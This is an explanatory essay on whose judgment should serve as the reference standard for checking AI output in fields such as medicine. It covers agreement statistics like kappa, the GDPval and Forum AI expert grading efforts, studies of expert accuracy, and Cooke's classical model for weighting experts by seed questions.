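# Whose Judgment Should Set the Standard When Overseeing AI in Specialized Fields

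## Using human judgment as the standard for checking AI

People who build, test and use AI models check much of the output against human judgment. In medicine, law, science and engineering, the person responsible for the checking, the overseer, has to decide whose judgment to use. Suppose a language model works out an antibiotic dose for a very heavy patient with weak kidneys. Its written steps, known as a reasoning trace, estimate how fast the kidneys clear the drug, using a formula that needs the patient's weight. The model enters the full weight, which makes the kidneys look healthier than they are, but after rounding the dose is still in the recommended range. A nurse passes the trace because the dose looks normal and there is a reminder to check blood levels. A pharmacologist fails it because the same steps could overdose the next patient. Of a hundred web workers, eighty pass it because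 the arithmetic is correct and the explanation is easy to follow.

The nurse and the pharmacologist are recognised experts, people whom others treat as experts because of their credentials, experience or reputation. A lay judge is one person without training in the field who evaluates a model's work. The web workers are a crowd, meaning many people, mostly not specialists, whose separate judgments are combined. To test how good any of these judges are, an overseer can mix in seed questions (also called calibration questions), such as old dosing cases. The overseer knows the right answers to these questions, or will learn them, but the judge does not know them.

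### Four uses of a reference standard

Whichever verdict the overseer records becomes part of the reference standard, the set of judgments used to score a model's output. Overseers use this standard in four ways, and a mistake in it causes different problems in each.

Human judgments shape the model during training. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, developers fit a second model (the reward model) to their preferences, and the reward model is then used to train the first. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method assumes human judgments, suitably combined, are valid evidence of what the model should do. If the graders approve the shortcut with the patient's weight, the model learns it and applies it to patients whose cases no grader saw.

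A benchmark is a fixed test with an answer key, so errors in the key distort a model's score but don't change the model. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can compute medical risk scores from patient notes. Its builders had GPT-4 extract the relevant facts from each note and used scripts to apply the scoring formula, so each answer in the key is an estimate of what a careful physician would say. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, recomputed the 1,047 test answers with five runs of another model, which never saw the original key, and kept an answer only if at least four runs agreed on it. They concluded that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the note. Three physicians then answered 50 of the most contested cases. The recomputed answers matched the physicians'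 answers 74% of the time, while the original answers matched 20% of the time. These cases were among the worst in the benchmark, so the percentages don't represent the whole test. Only one physician judged each case, so any mistake that physician made would also affect the comparison.

Leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original answer key than against the recomputed one. Ye and colleagues also trained models on each set of answers, with everything else held equal. The model trained on the recomputed answers scored 13.5 points higher on the physician-labelled cases. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) describes the benchmark's maintained successor, which has corrected answers.

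People cannot read everything that models write, so overseers increasingly use an AI judge, a model that grades model output, and check it against human verdicts on a sample. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, GPT-4o graded chatbot conversations involving suicide risk, and its chance-corrected agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. A flawed human standard leads the overseer to pick the wrong judge, which then repeats the flaw across every output it grades. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, found this with ratings of toxic comments. The usual procedure makes human raters choose yes or no even when they consider both reasonable, and people and models choose differently in such cases. The AI judge ranked best by this procedure performed 34% worse than the one ranked best when the researchers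 allowed for several reasonable ratings. Toxicity is not a specialist subject, but the same problem can arise in specialized fields when raters consider more than one answer reasonable.

Some AI overseers are not checked against human judgment. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of AI judges in health care. Thirteen involved no human expert, and the other 36 involved a median of three experts.

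The last use is live review, in which a person checks an output before anyone acts on it. Li and colleagues propose a framework that makes this the main safeguard for tasks of moderate risk, such as summarizing patient records. The reviewer's judgment is the standard, and there is usually no second reviewer to correct a mistake. If the reviewer approves a bad output, it reaches the patient, while rejecting a good one wastes time or discards good advice.

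### Three kinds of question

How far an overseer can rely on a human judge's verdict depends on what the judge has to decide. Some parts of the dosing case have answers that can be checked today: the right formula, the arithmetic, and the published range. On those parts, the overseer can test the judge as well as the model.

The overseer learns only later whether the dose cured the infection without harming the kidneys. Until then, the overseer has to rely on somebody's judgment, and can score that judgment once the outcome is known. Even then, the outcome is only for the dose the patient got, and nobody learns what another dose would have done.

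Whether a faster cure is worth a given risk to the kidneys depends partly on values. Two pharmacologists who knew all the facts could still answer differently, and so could the patient. Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating can be correct. They separate three reasons why human ratings of the same item vary, only one of which is plainly error: raters make mistakes, understand the task differently, or have to choose one option on the form when they would accept two.

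A single grade for a whole trace mixes all of this together. A rubric, which is a written list of grading criteria, can separate it, so that the pharmacologist grades the formula on one line and the acceptability of the risk on another. Seed questions help with the formula and, once the outcome is known, with that too. They cannot settle how much risk is worth taking, because the overseer has no right answer to withhold from the judges.

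### Reliability, validity and calibration

Reliability is how consistently judges give the same verdict on the same item. Validity is how well their verdicts match the truth, or the outcome that matters. Two nurses who pass every dose inside the usual range will almost always agree, but both will pass the trace with the wrong weight in it. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI judges. A judge from the same family as the model it grades has learned from the same data and has the same gaps, so high agreement between them may come from accurate grading or from shared ignorance, and an overseer cannot tell which from the agreement figure.

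When a question has one right answer, poor reliability limits validity. If two judges disagree on 12 of 100 pass-or-fail items, they have made at least 12 mistakes between them. This doesn't follow for questions of values, where two judges can disagree without either being mistaken.

Calibration is the match between how sure a judge is and how often the judge is right. A pharmacologist who is 90% sure about each of 100 doses is well calibrated if about 90 turn out to be right. A colleague who is right equally often but always claims certainty is poorly calibrated. Good calibration alone does not make a judge useful. Anyone who knows that nine in ten traces are sound can give every trace a 90% chance of being sound and be perfectly calibrated without ever picking out a bad one. An overseer learns nothing about calibration and little about validity by comparing judges with each other. Measuring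 either requires questions with known answers, so some methods of combining expert judgments first score the experts on such "seed questions".

### Measuring agreement

Agreement is much easier to measure than validity because it doesn't require known answers, but the percentage of items on which judges agree is misleading when most of the items are good. Suppose two judges grade 100 reasoning traces. Both pass 84, both fail 4, and they disagree on 12, with each judge passing 6 that the other fails.

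| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 84 | 6 |
| Judge A fails | 6 | 4 |

Raw agreement is 88 out of 100, or 0.88. But each judge passes 90 traces, and two judges who passed 90% of traces at random would also agree most of the time. Both would pass a trace with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance alone gives 0.82. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that chance left available:

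κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The low kappa here reflects a disagreement the overseer should care about. Of the 16 traces that at least one judge failed, both failed only 4. If each judge had passed half the traces and they had still disagreed on 12, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.76.

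Agreement statistics such as kappa are often low or undefined in evaluations of health models, even when raters mostly agree, because current models give mostly acceptable answers. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters using two clinical rubrics gave identical scores to 98.2% of 110 answers, yet weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.491, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 1. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, two evaluators agreed on the diagnosis item for all 120 answers, but kappa could not be calculated because every answer fell into one category. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of advice on health after childbirth, found poor reliability among three clinical experts on correctness and safety, and suggests that uniformly high scores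 left them few differences to detect. A low kappa on sets like these is weak evidence against the judges. To find out whether judges can catch bad answers, an overseer has to give them more bad answers, and should publish the raw counts next to kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation also recur in this literature. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement and can fall below zero, but it also works with any number of judges, ordered or numeric scales, and missing grades. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, alpha was −0.203 on one of the factors that three psychiatrists rated. The intraclass correlation, used for numeric scores, is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the answers. It can describe either a single judge or the average of a panel.

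In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored answers about diabetic kidney disease for accuracy. The intraclass correlation was 0.647 for one rater and 0.902 for the mean of all five. The second figure is higher because averaging cancelled much of the raters' separate noise, not because individual raters were more consistent. Averaging would not have removed any mistake they all made.

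The choice of statistic also depends on the form of the grades. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, report that studies of AI judges commonly use kappa or the intraclass correlation for categories and ordered ratings, ordinary correlations for continuous scores, and win rates when the judge picks the better of two answers. A high correlation does not mean that the scores match, because the scores of a judge who marks every answer one point too low still correlate perfectly with the standard.

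### How human evaluation is usually done

Among specialised fields, health care has the most thorough surveys of practice. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people graded the answers of language models, nearly all testing ChatGPT. In 51 of the studies, all the evaluators were clinicians of a single specialty. Forty-seven studies used panels of five or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two people. Evaluators usually graded on a five-point scale or a rubric that the researchers had written themselves; established questionnaires were rare. Some studies asked clinicians to judge whether patients would find an answer understandable or empathetic, though clinicians have no obvious advantage over patients in judging this. The limitation the studies reported most often was the subjectivity of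 their evaluators.

"Reliability" in that review means the trustworthiness of the model's answers. Yang and colleagues did not count how many studies measured agreement between evaluators, but an older review gives some idea. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) covered 142 studies and listed the eleven most common statistical analyses. Cohen's kappa appeared in five studies and the intraclass correlation in three, and Krippendorff's alpha was not on the list. Only 41 studies said that evaluators were blind to the source of the answers. Studies of clinical decision support, where mistakes are dangerous, had a median of two evaluators. Outside medicine, Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback in which most methods sections gave no agreement statistic. The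 newer health studies described above do report agreement, so practice may be improving, but much of the published work gives readers no way to tell whether a second panel would have given the same grades.

In health care, the default standard is the judgment of a few clinicians from one specialty. This reflects one of five positions on whose judgment to use. Its defenders hold that recognised experts should set the standard because they notice errors that other people miss. Critics of credentials would rely on people who have judged accurately on questions with known answers, whatever their titles. Advocates of crowds would pool the separate judgments of many non-specialists so that individual errors cancel out. Researchers who expect models to become more capable than their graders would have a lay judge decide with help from AI that points out flaws or argues the case. Some who have studied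 how experts differ would keep the disagreement in the standard instead of averaging it into one grade.

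## The case for recognised experts, and whether their standing predicts accuracy

Only a grader who knew what the formula was for could spot the wrong weight in the dosing trace. People who want recognised experts to set the standard believe such errors are common in specialized fields.

### What specialists notice

Psychologists first studied this kind of skill in chess. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly see the most promising moves, which mediocre players often don't consider. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces on sight. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes similar skill in other work. Commanders of fire crews usually think of one plan, run through it in their heads, and act on it if it seems to work. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby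 was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but researchers took them through particular cases in detail and listed the signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

An overseer writing a rubric from textbooks would have left those signs out, and a lay judge following it would have missed them.

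Spence and Brucks (1997), in *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments*, compared experts and novices on a complex, partly structured problem. The experts used fewer but more informative pieces of information, and their judgments were more accurate and closer to one another. Spence and Brucks argue that the gap between experts and novices should be widest on problems like this and narrowest on those that are fully structured or have no structure. That makes sense, because a novice can follow the steps of a fully structured problem, and even an expert has little to go on when there is no structure. Many reasoning traces in medicine and law probably fall between these extremes.

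The other argument for recognised experts is that they can be held accountable. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, compare an AI company that evaluates its own models to a firm that audits its own accounts. They want outside evaluation that visibly rests on identifiable human experts. An overseer can ask a named specialist to explain a verdict, and a patient or regulator can challenge it. This accountability would have some value even if specialists were no more accurate than other judges. However, independence depends on who pays the judges, and an outside body could also hire a crowd of non-specialists. The stronger reason to use experts is that professionals have a reputation, and often a licence, to lose.

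### When expertise is real

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgment goes wrong, and Klein had studied the successes of people like the fire commanders, so they expected to disagree. They ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. First, the environment must contain cues that reliably go with outcomes, whether or not the expert can name them. Second, the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. If either condition is missing, a correct intuition is luck. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

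Burning buildings and sick infants meet the first condition. Share prices don't, because a publicly known cue that predicted a price would already have changed it. Long-range political events don't either. When Philip Tetlock tested experienced experts on forecasting them, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to be good at guessing which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his guesses by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

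Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, used differences between tasks to explain why researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts. Those who found experts badly flawed had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Those who found them highly skilled had studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable. In Shanteau's theory, competence requires a suitable task as well as knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills and good decision strategies. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review, astronomers, test pilots, accountants, livestock judges and insurance analysts performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors performed well at some of their tasks and poorly at others.

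Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they believe it is the rule. An auditor who is good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. The same credential covers both tasks, and the auditor may not know where the skill ends. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt sure that he understood each candidate, and he remained sure after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Kahneman and Klein conclude that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. They add that people in professions with clear feedback and direct consequences for error, such as engineers and weather forecasters, seem better at recognising the limits of their competence.

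For an overseer, this means considering the task before the expert's job title. A hospital pharmacologist sees the blood levels that follow a dose and so can learn which choices turn out badly. But someone who grades a model's traces may never learn whether they were right to pass a trace in a test set. The pharmacologist's skill carries over to grading only to the extent that grading relies on the same cues as treating patients.

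Goldfarb and colleagues cite the two conditions in support of using experts, and suggest that important tasks in medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment may meet them. But Shanteau classed intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. Both claims could be true, since a profession can be good at one task and bad at another. In that case, the overseer needs evidence about the particular task.

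### Professionals grading blind in GDPval

The best-known large test that relies on professional graders is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers. The task writers had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten applicants got through.

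Other professionals from the same occupation graded the results for 220 of the tasks. Each grader saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human professional and the others by models. The grader then ranked the pieces and gave written reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers ran each model three times on each task and had three people grade each result.

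To measure agreement, OpenAI scored a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so opposite preferences score 0 and a tie against a preference scores 0.5. Average agreement was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between the experts and an automated grader built on GPT-5. OpenAI rounds these to 71% and 66% and describes the grader as only 5% below the experts.

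Neither figure corrects for chance agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues consider the usual statistics for this correction less suitable because their verdicts have three ordered values, but Krippendorff's alpha works for ordered values. Two graders who tossed coins and never declared a tie would agree 50% of the time. If that were the right baseline, the experts would score about 0.42 on a scale like kappa's and the automated grader about 0.31, which makes the gap look larger.

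The true figures are probably lower, because chance agreement rises when one side usually wins. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the paper's cost analysis, beat the human professional in only 12.5% of comparisons. Two graders who each picked GPT-4o at random 12.5% of the time, again without ties, would agree 78% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to weaker work being easier to tell apart from a professional's, but higher chance agreement may explain some of it.

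Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since graders considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness. Still, one expert's verdict did not very reliably match another's. The researchers asked other experts from the same occupation to rate how badly GPT-5 had failed on tasks where a grader had ranked its work below the human's. In 23% of these ratings, the second expert thought the model's work was better.

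Blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, so graders could have guessed where the work came from. The automated grader agreed less with the experts on work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output.

GDPval shows that experts can grade long, realistic work at scale if someone pays for their time, but not that their verdicts are right. The graders' authority comes from their occupation and experience. Patwardhan and colleagues report no test of the graders on comparisons with a known answer, and nobody used the work to see whether the preferred version did its job better.

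### Turning expert interviews into an AI judge

Experts take over an hour per comparison, so they can grade only a small share of what models write. Forum AI, a company that sells expert-based evaluation, tries to get around this by having experts define the standard and an AI judge apply it. Goldfarb and colleagues, who describe the method, are all affiliated with the company.

The company begins by interviewing senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders. Interviewers show them model-written answers and ask what they noticed, what they compared it with, and what would have changed their minds. The interviews adapt the method that researchers used with the neonatal nurses. A small group inside the company then turns the interviews into written standards, each with a rating scale and a space for reasons, and revises them until outside experts can apply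 them consistently.

Other experts use these standards to label a set of model answers. When they disagree, a senior expert decides. If it seems to be a deep disagreement between reasonable people, it goes to a larger group and finally to a majority vote. Engineers then adjust the AI judge until it matches these labels about as well as the experts match one another, or until it stops improving. The standards stay fixed during this stage, so the engineers can't improve the score by redefining what the experts meant.

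In the first application, the AI judge assesses answers about the news. It sorts each cited source into one of six types, flags state-controlled outlets, and decides whether the answer is neutral. If it isn't, the judge also labels its political lean. Two experts who had not written the source standards labelled the sources, and two experts labelled neutrality and lean. The table gives the results on answers not used for tuning. F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that are correct by the experts' standard with the share of the experts' labels that the judge finds.

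| Judgment | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | AI judge against the settled expert labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Political lean narrowly missed the minimum alpha of 0.67 that the company had set. The alpha and F1 columns aren't comparable, because F1 doesn't correct for chance. Goldfarb and colleagues write that they also use alpha for the AI judge during tuning, to put people and machine on the same scale, but they report only F1 for the final test.

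Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their expert-guided judge with two AI coding agents that had to invent their own way of rating sources. The judge's agreement with the experts on which sources were bad had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. They take this as evidence that a capable model can't replace expert guidance. But the experts had decided which types of source counted as bad, and the agents saw neither those categories nor any labelled examples, so they may have done badly because they were using a different definition. When ranking whole answers by the quality of their sources, even the expert-guided judge had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts.

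Older evidence suggests that a fixed procedure based on an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments and tested it on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same weights every time. An AI judge could likewise remove an expert's inconsistency, but it would keep any mistake that the expert makes every time.

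All of these figures measure agreement with experts. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus "is not the same as objective truth" and that a different panel of equally qualified people might have set different targets. Candidates for Forum AI's panels work through practice cases before joining, but the company assesses how carefully they reason, not whether their answers match its own. Goldfarb and colleagues also argue that AI companies cannot credibly grade their own products, and the same objection applies to Forum AI's test of its own method.

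### Whether standing predicts accuracy

GDPval and Forum AI both assume that people with the right background give the right verdicts. Researchers have tested that assumption most thoroughly in structured expert elicitation, where analysts ask experts to estimate quantities that nobody can yet measure. In one form, the experts also answer seed questions.

*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) collected 33 such studies, carried out between 2006 and March 2015. The roughly 320 participants were established experts, and most answered about ten seed questions. For each question they gave a middle estimate and a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. Each expert received a statistical accuracy score, which is roughly the probability that someone whose ranges were sound would do at least as badly by chance.

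Only 87 of the experts, about 27%, scored above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. Bad luck can't explain much of this, since it should put only about 16 in 320 sound experts below the 0.05 cut-off. About a fifth of the studies had no accurate expert, while one had twelve.

In one of the studies, nine specialists answered questions about the damage that invasive species do to the Great Lakes. The seed questions were also about the lakes, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed in 2006. All nine specialists had strong professional qualifications, but their scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. A selection committee would have had no obvious way to tell the highest scorers from the lowest by reading their CVs.

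Colleagues may know which experts in their field are good. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 123 experts at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, in fields such as public health, frog biology and weed ecology. Participants introduced themselves, then privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do. They then answered between five and ten factual questions about their field, discussed the answers, and answered again.

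People with more years of experience received higher ratings in all six workshops, while publications correlated significantly with ratings in only two. Participants largely agreed about who the experts were. People's ratings of themselves correlated with the ratings others gave them at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most participants were strangers and had only a minute's introduction to judge by.

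These ratings predicted accuracy poorly. The six correlations between a person's rating and the error in their final answers ranged from −0.47 to 0.12, and none was statistically significant. A negative correlation means that more highly rated people were closer to the truth. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them.

That reading is fair, but the groups were small. With 13 people, even a correlation of −0.47 isn't significant. Five of the six final correlations were negative, though one was almost zero, and they average about −0.2. Reputation may carry a little information, but too little to rely on. In most of the workshops, the group's average answer after discussion was at least as accurate as its most respected member's answer beforehand.

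Weighting experts by citations has also done poorly. Colson and Cooke report that an earlier comparison found it can produce combined estimates with "unacceptably low" statistical accuracy. They also cite a 2013 study in which experts' rankings of one another didn't match their performance. Cooke co-wrote both studies and devised the method of scoring experts on seed questions, so he has an interest in showing that the alternatives fail. The workshops provide some separate support for the finding on peer ratings, though their procedure also drew on his methods.

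Training matters even where rank makes no difference. In *Human Cognitive Neuroscience as It Is Taught*, undergraduates scored 59% on a test of research methods, while doctoral students and the more senior postdoctoral researchers both scored 74%. People who called themselves experts scored 81%, compared with 66% for those who said they weren't. But what people meant by "expert" depended on their academic background. Those with a first degree in a methods subject who said they were not experts scored 86%, ahead of the self-described experts from biology (83%) and psychology (79%).

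### Specialists who agreed and were wrong

An overseer who can't go by reputation can't always rely on agreement among specialists either, as a study of web-page design shows. Companies often test two versions of a page by showing each to different visitors and counting which version leads more of them to buy or sign up. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 people with at least two years' experience of running these tests to predict the winners of 50 real ones. The original page had won half of the tests and the new version the other half, all with statistically significant results.

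The 15 specialists were right 48.5% of the time, and their kappa against the real results was −0.03. Taking a majority vote didn't help, with 24 of 50 correct. They were no more accurate when they felt confident (49.3%). Yet their average kappa with one another was 0.53, which is respectable by the standards of many grading panels. Dooskin estimates that they provided only about as much information as 1.8 independent judges, because they shared the same ideas about which designs work.

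Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company whose own AI tool predicts the results of such tests, and the tool's modest record looks better if human specialists score at chance. The paper states this conflict of interest and labels the result exploratory. The study also used only fifty questions, and the confidence interval for kappa, from −0.24 to 0.17, does not rule out slight skill. However, an older survey that Dooskin recounts also suggests that specialists predict poorly. More than 200 practitioners tried to predict the results of eight real tests, with a prize for getting six right. Nobody won the prize, and the average was 2.3 correct.

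Kahneman and Klein's first condition may explain this. The specialists had practice and presumably saw the results of their own tests, but their environment seems to have few regularities to learn. When Dooskin tried to predict winners from how the same type of page change had done in other tests, the predictions were barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.015). The specialists' result is therefore weak evidence about pharmacologists, whose field is much more regular. It still shows that agreement figures can mislead. An overseer who saw only the 0.53 would have thought the panel was sound, and agreement is also the main evidence offered for the expert graders in GDPval and at Forum AI.

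### How far the tests apply to grading

Defenders of experts can reply that grading is a different task from the ones these studies tested. In the elicitation studies, experts estimated quantities they didn't know and said how sure they were, and the web specialists made forecasts. A grader reads a finished answer, and any mistake in it is there on the page. A pharmacologist whose 90% ranges are far too narrow might still notice every wrong weight in a formula.

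This reply has some merit, because people lose points on the statistical accuracy score for misjudging their own uncertainty, even when their best guesses are reasonable. In the Great Lakes study, the analysts made one combined estimate from the two best-scoring experts and another from all nine. The two had similar middle estimates of the damage and differed mainly in the width of their ranges. The reply works less well against Burgman and colleagues, who scored the experts' best guesses and ignored their ranges. But those experts were still estimating unknown numbers, not looking for errors.

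These studies compared experts with other experts, so they don't show that untrained people would have done as well. Burgman and colleagues write that experts' estimates within their own field are generally better than lay estimates. The results are a reason not to pick the most eminent specialist over a less well-known one, but they give no reason to replace both with someone who has never studied the subject.

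However, the few studies of judging finished work are only partly reassuring. In *Don't overthink it*, experts and novices looked for errors in diagrams of business processes. The experts who performed best overall were better than weaker experts at recognising error-free diagrams, but they were no better at finding errors and seem to have missed more. For an overseer checking drug doses, missing an error is more dangerous than flagging a correct dose.

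*Adaptation and fallibility in experts' judgments of novice performers* reports that expertise made people more accurate at judging high-level competitions but less accurate at judging low-level ones. It suggests that experts get used to near-ideal performance, so poor performances start to look alike to them. If the same applies to grading models, experts should be good at telling two good answers apart but may be less useful for picking the better of two bad ones, which an overseer needs to do when training a model that is still weak.

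Neither study involved AI output, and business diagrams and competitions are very different from medicine or law. But the studies do show that the reply needs evidence of skill at finding errors. The reply also covers only part of a grader's work. Someone who grades treatment advice has to judge whether the treatment is likely to succeed, and someone who grades a contract may have to judge whether a court would enforce a clause. These are forecasts, so the evidence from elicitation applies to them directly, as it does whenever graders report how confident they are in a verdict.

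There is good reason to think that specialist training helps people find errors in their field, but much less reason to think that, among trained people, those with the most senior titles or the longest publication lists find the most errors.

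## The case for judges tested on questions with known answers

If neither titles nor reputation shows which trained people are accurate, an overseer can test them on questions with known answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed a way of doing this in 1988. Analysts have since used the method, known as the classical model, in more than a hundred expert panels on subjects from volcanoes to investment banking.

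In an article for Resources, Cooke calls expert judgment an embarrassment to science, because scientists use it constantly and would rather not discuss it. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first documented its experts' estimates in 1975, the experts disagreed widely, which raised the question of whom to believe. Cooke argues that a judgment counts as scientific data only if somebody can check it.

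Colson and Cooke point out that anyone can compare an expert's stated judgment with what turns out to be true, though nobody can confirm that it matches what the expert really believes, because the only way to learn the belief is to ask. Most panels never compare their members' judgments with the truth, and instead ask the public to trust their members' credentials.

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains that the experts in such a study commit beforehand to a method for combining their answers. They don't have to agree on an answer. The method suits quantities that could be measured in principle but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to people. A panel is unnecessary for the speed of light, which is easy to look up, and is no use in a field without real expertise.

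### From three numbers to a weight

The analyst starts with the target questions, which need expert judgment. In the dosing case, one could be how many of 1,000 very heavy patients with weak kidneys would suffer kidney damage on the model's recommended dose. The analyst then adds seed questions from the same field, such as how many cases of kidney damage with a related drug will appear in a hospital report due next month.

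For every question, each expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below, respectively. For example, an expert who answers 10, 30 and 80 patients has a best guess of 30 and thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value is between 10 and 80.

The simplest check is to count how many true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. With ten seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect one. For such an expert, the probability of three or more is 0.07, of four or more is 0.01, and of five or more is 0.002.

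The statistical accuracy score uses more detail. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, and a sound expert's true values should fall into them in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst works out the observed shares, s, and compares them with p:

T = 2N × the sum of s ln(s/p) over the four intervals

N is the number of seed questions, ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty interval adds nothing to T. T is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds T, which is roughly the chance that a sound expert would do this badly through bad luck.

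Suppose that three of ten true values lie above an expert's 95% values and none lie below the 5% values.

| Where the true value fell | Expected share (p) | Observed share (s) | s ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 0.45 | 0.3 | −0.122 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.538 |

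The last column adds up to 0.369, so T is 20 × 0.369 = 7.38 and the score is 0.06. If one of the three misses had been below the 5% value instead, the score would have been 0.31. The simple count is the same in both cases, but the full score is lower when all the misses are in the same direction.

Ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts, according to Cooke (2022) in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, and a sound expert would expect an average of only half a true value in each outer interval. The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because ten values can't divide exactly into the expected shares. Hanea and Nane describe two imaginary experts who give identical ranges. One scores 0.83, but the other gets four best guesses exactly right and scores only 0.39, because a true value equal to the best guess counts as falling in the interval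 below it. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between good scores. Defenders of the model reply that differences within real panels are usually large enough for a ten-question test to detect.

Accuracy alone isn't enough. An expert could give ranges so wide that all ten true values fell inside them, five on each side of the best guesses, and still score 0.55. The classical model therefore has a second score, for information. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that covers every expert's numbers and the true value, if known, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r is the share of this whole range that each of an expert's four intervals takes up, then:

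information = the sum of p ln(p/r) over the four intervals

An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. Hanea and Nane give examples for a percentage between 0 and 100, where the answer 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55 and the narrower answer 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14. The analyst averages this score over the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times information if the accuracy reaches a cutoff, and zero otherwise. The analyst then takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Under the theory behind the model, a cutoff is needed to ensure that experts get their best score in the long run only by stating what they really believe, but the theory doesn't determine its value. Analysts usually try each possible cutoff and keep the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. They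 can also fix it at 0.05 or 0.01, or set it low enough to include everyone.

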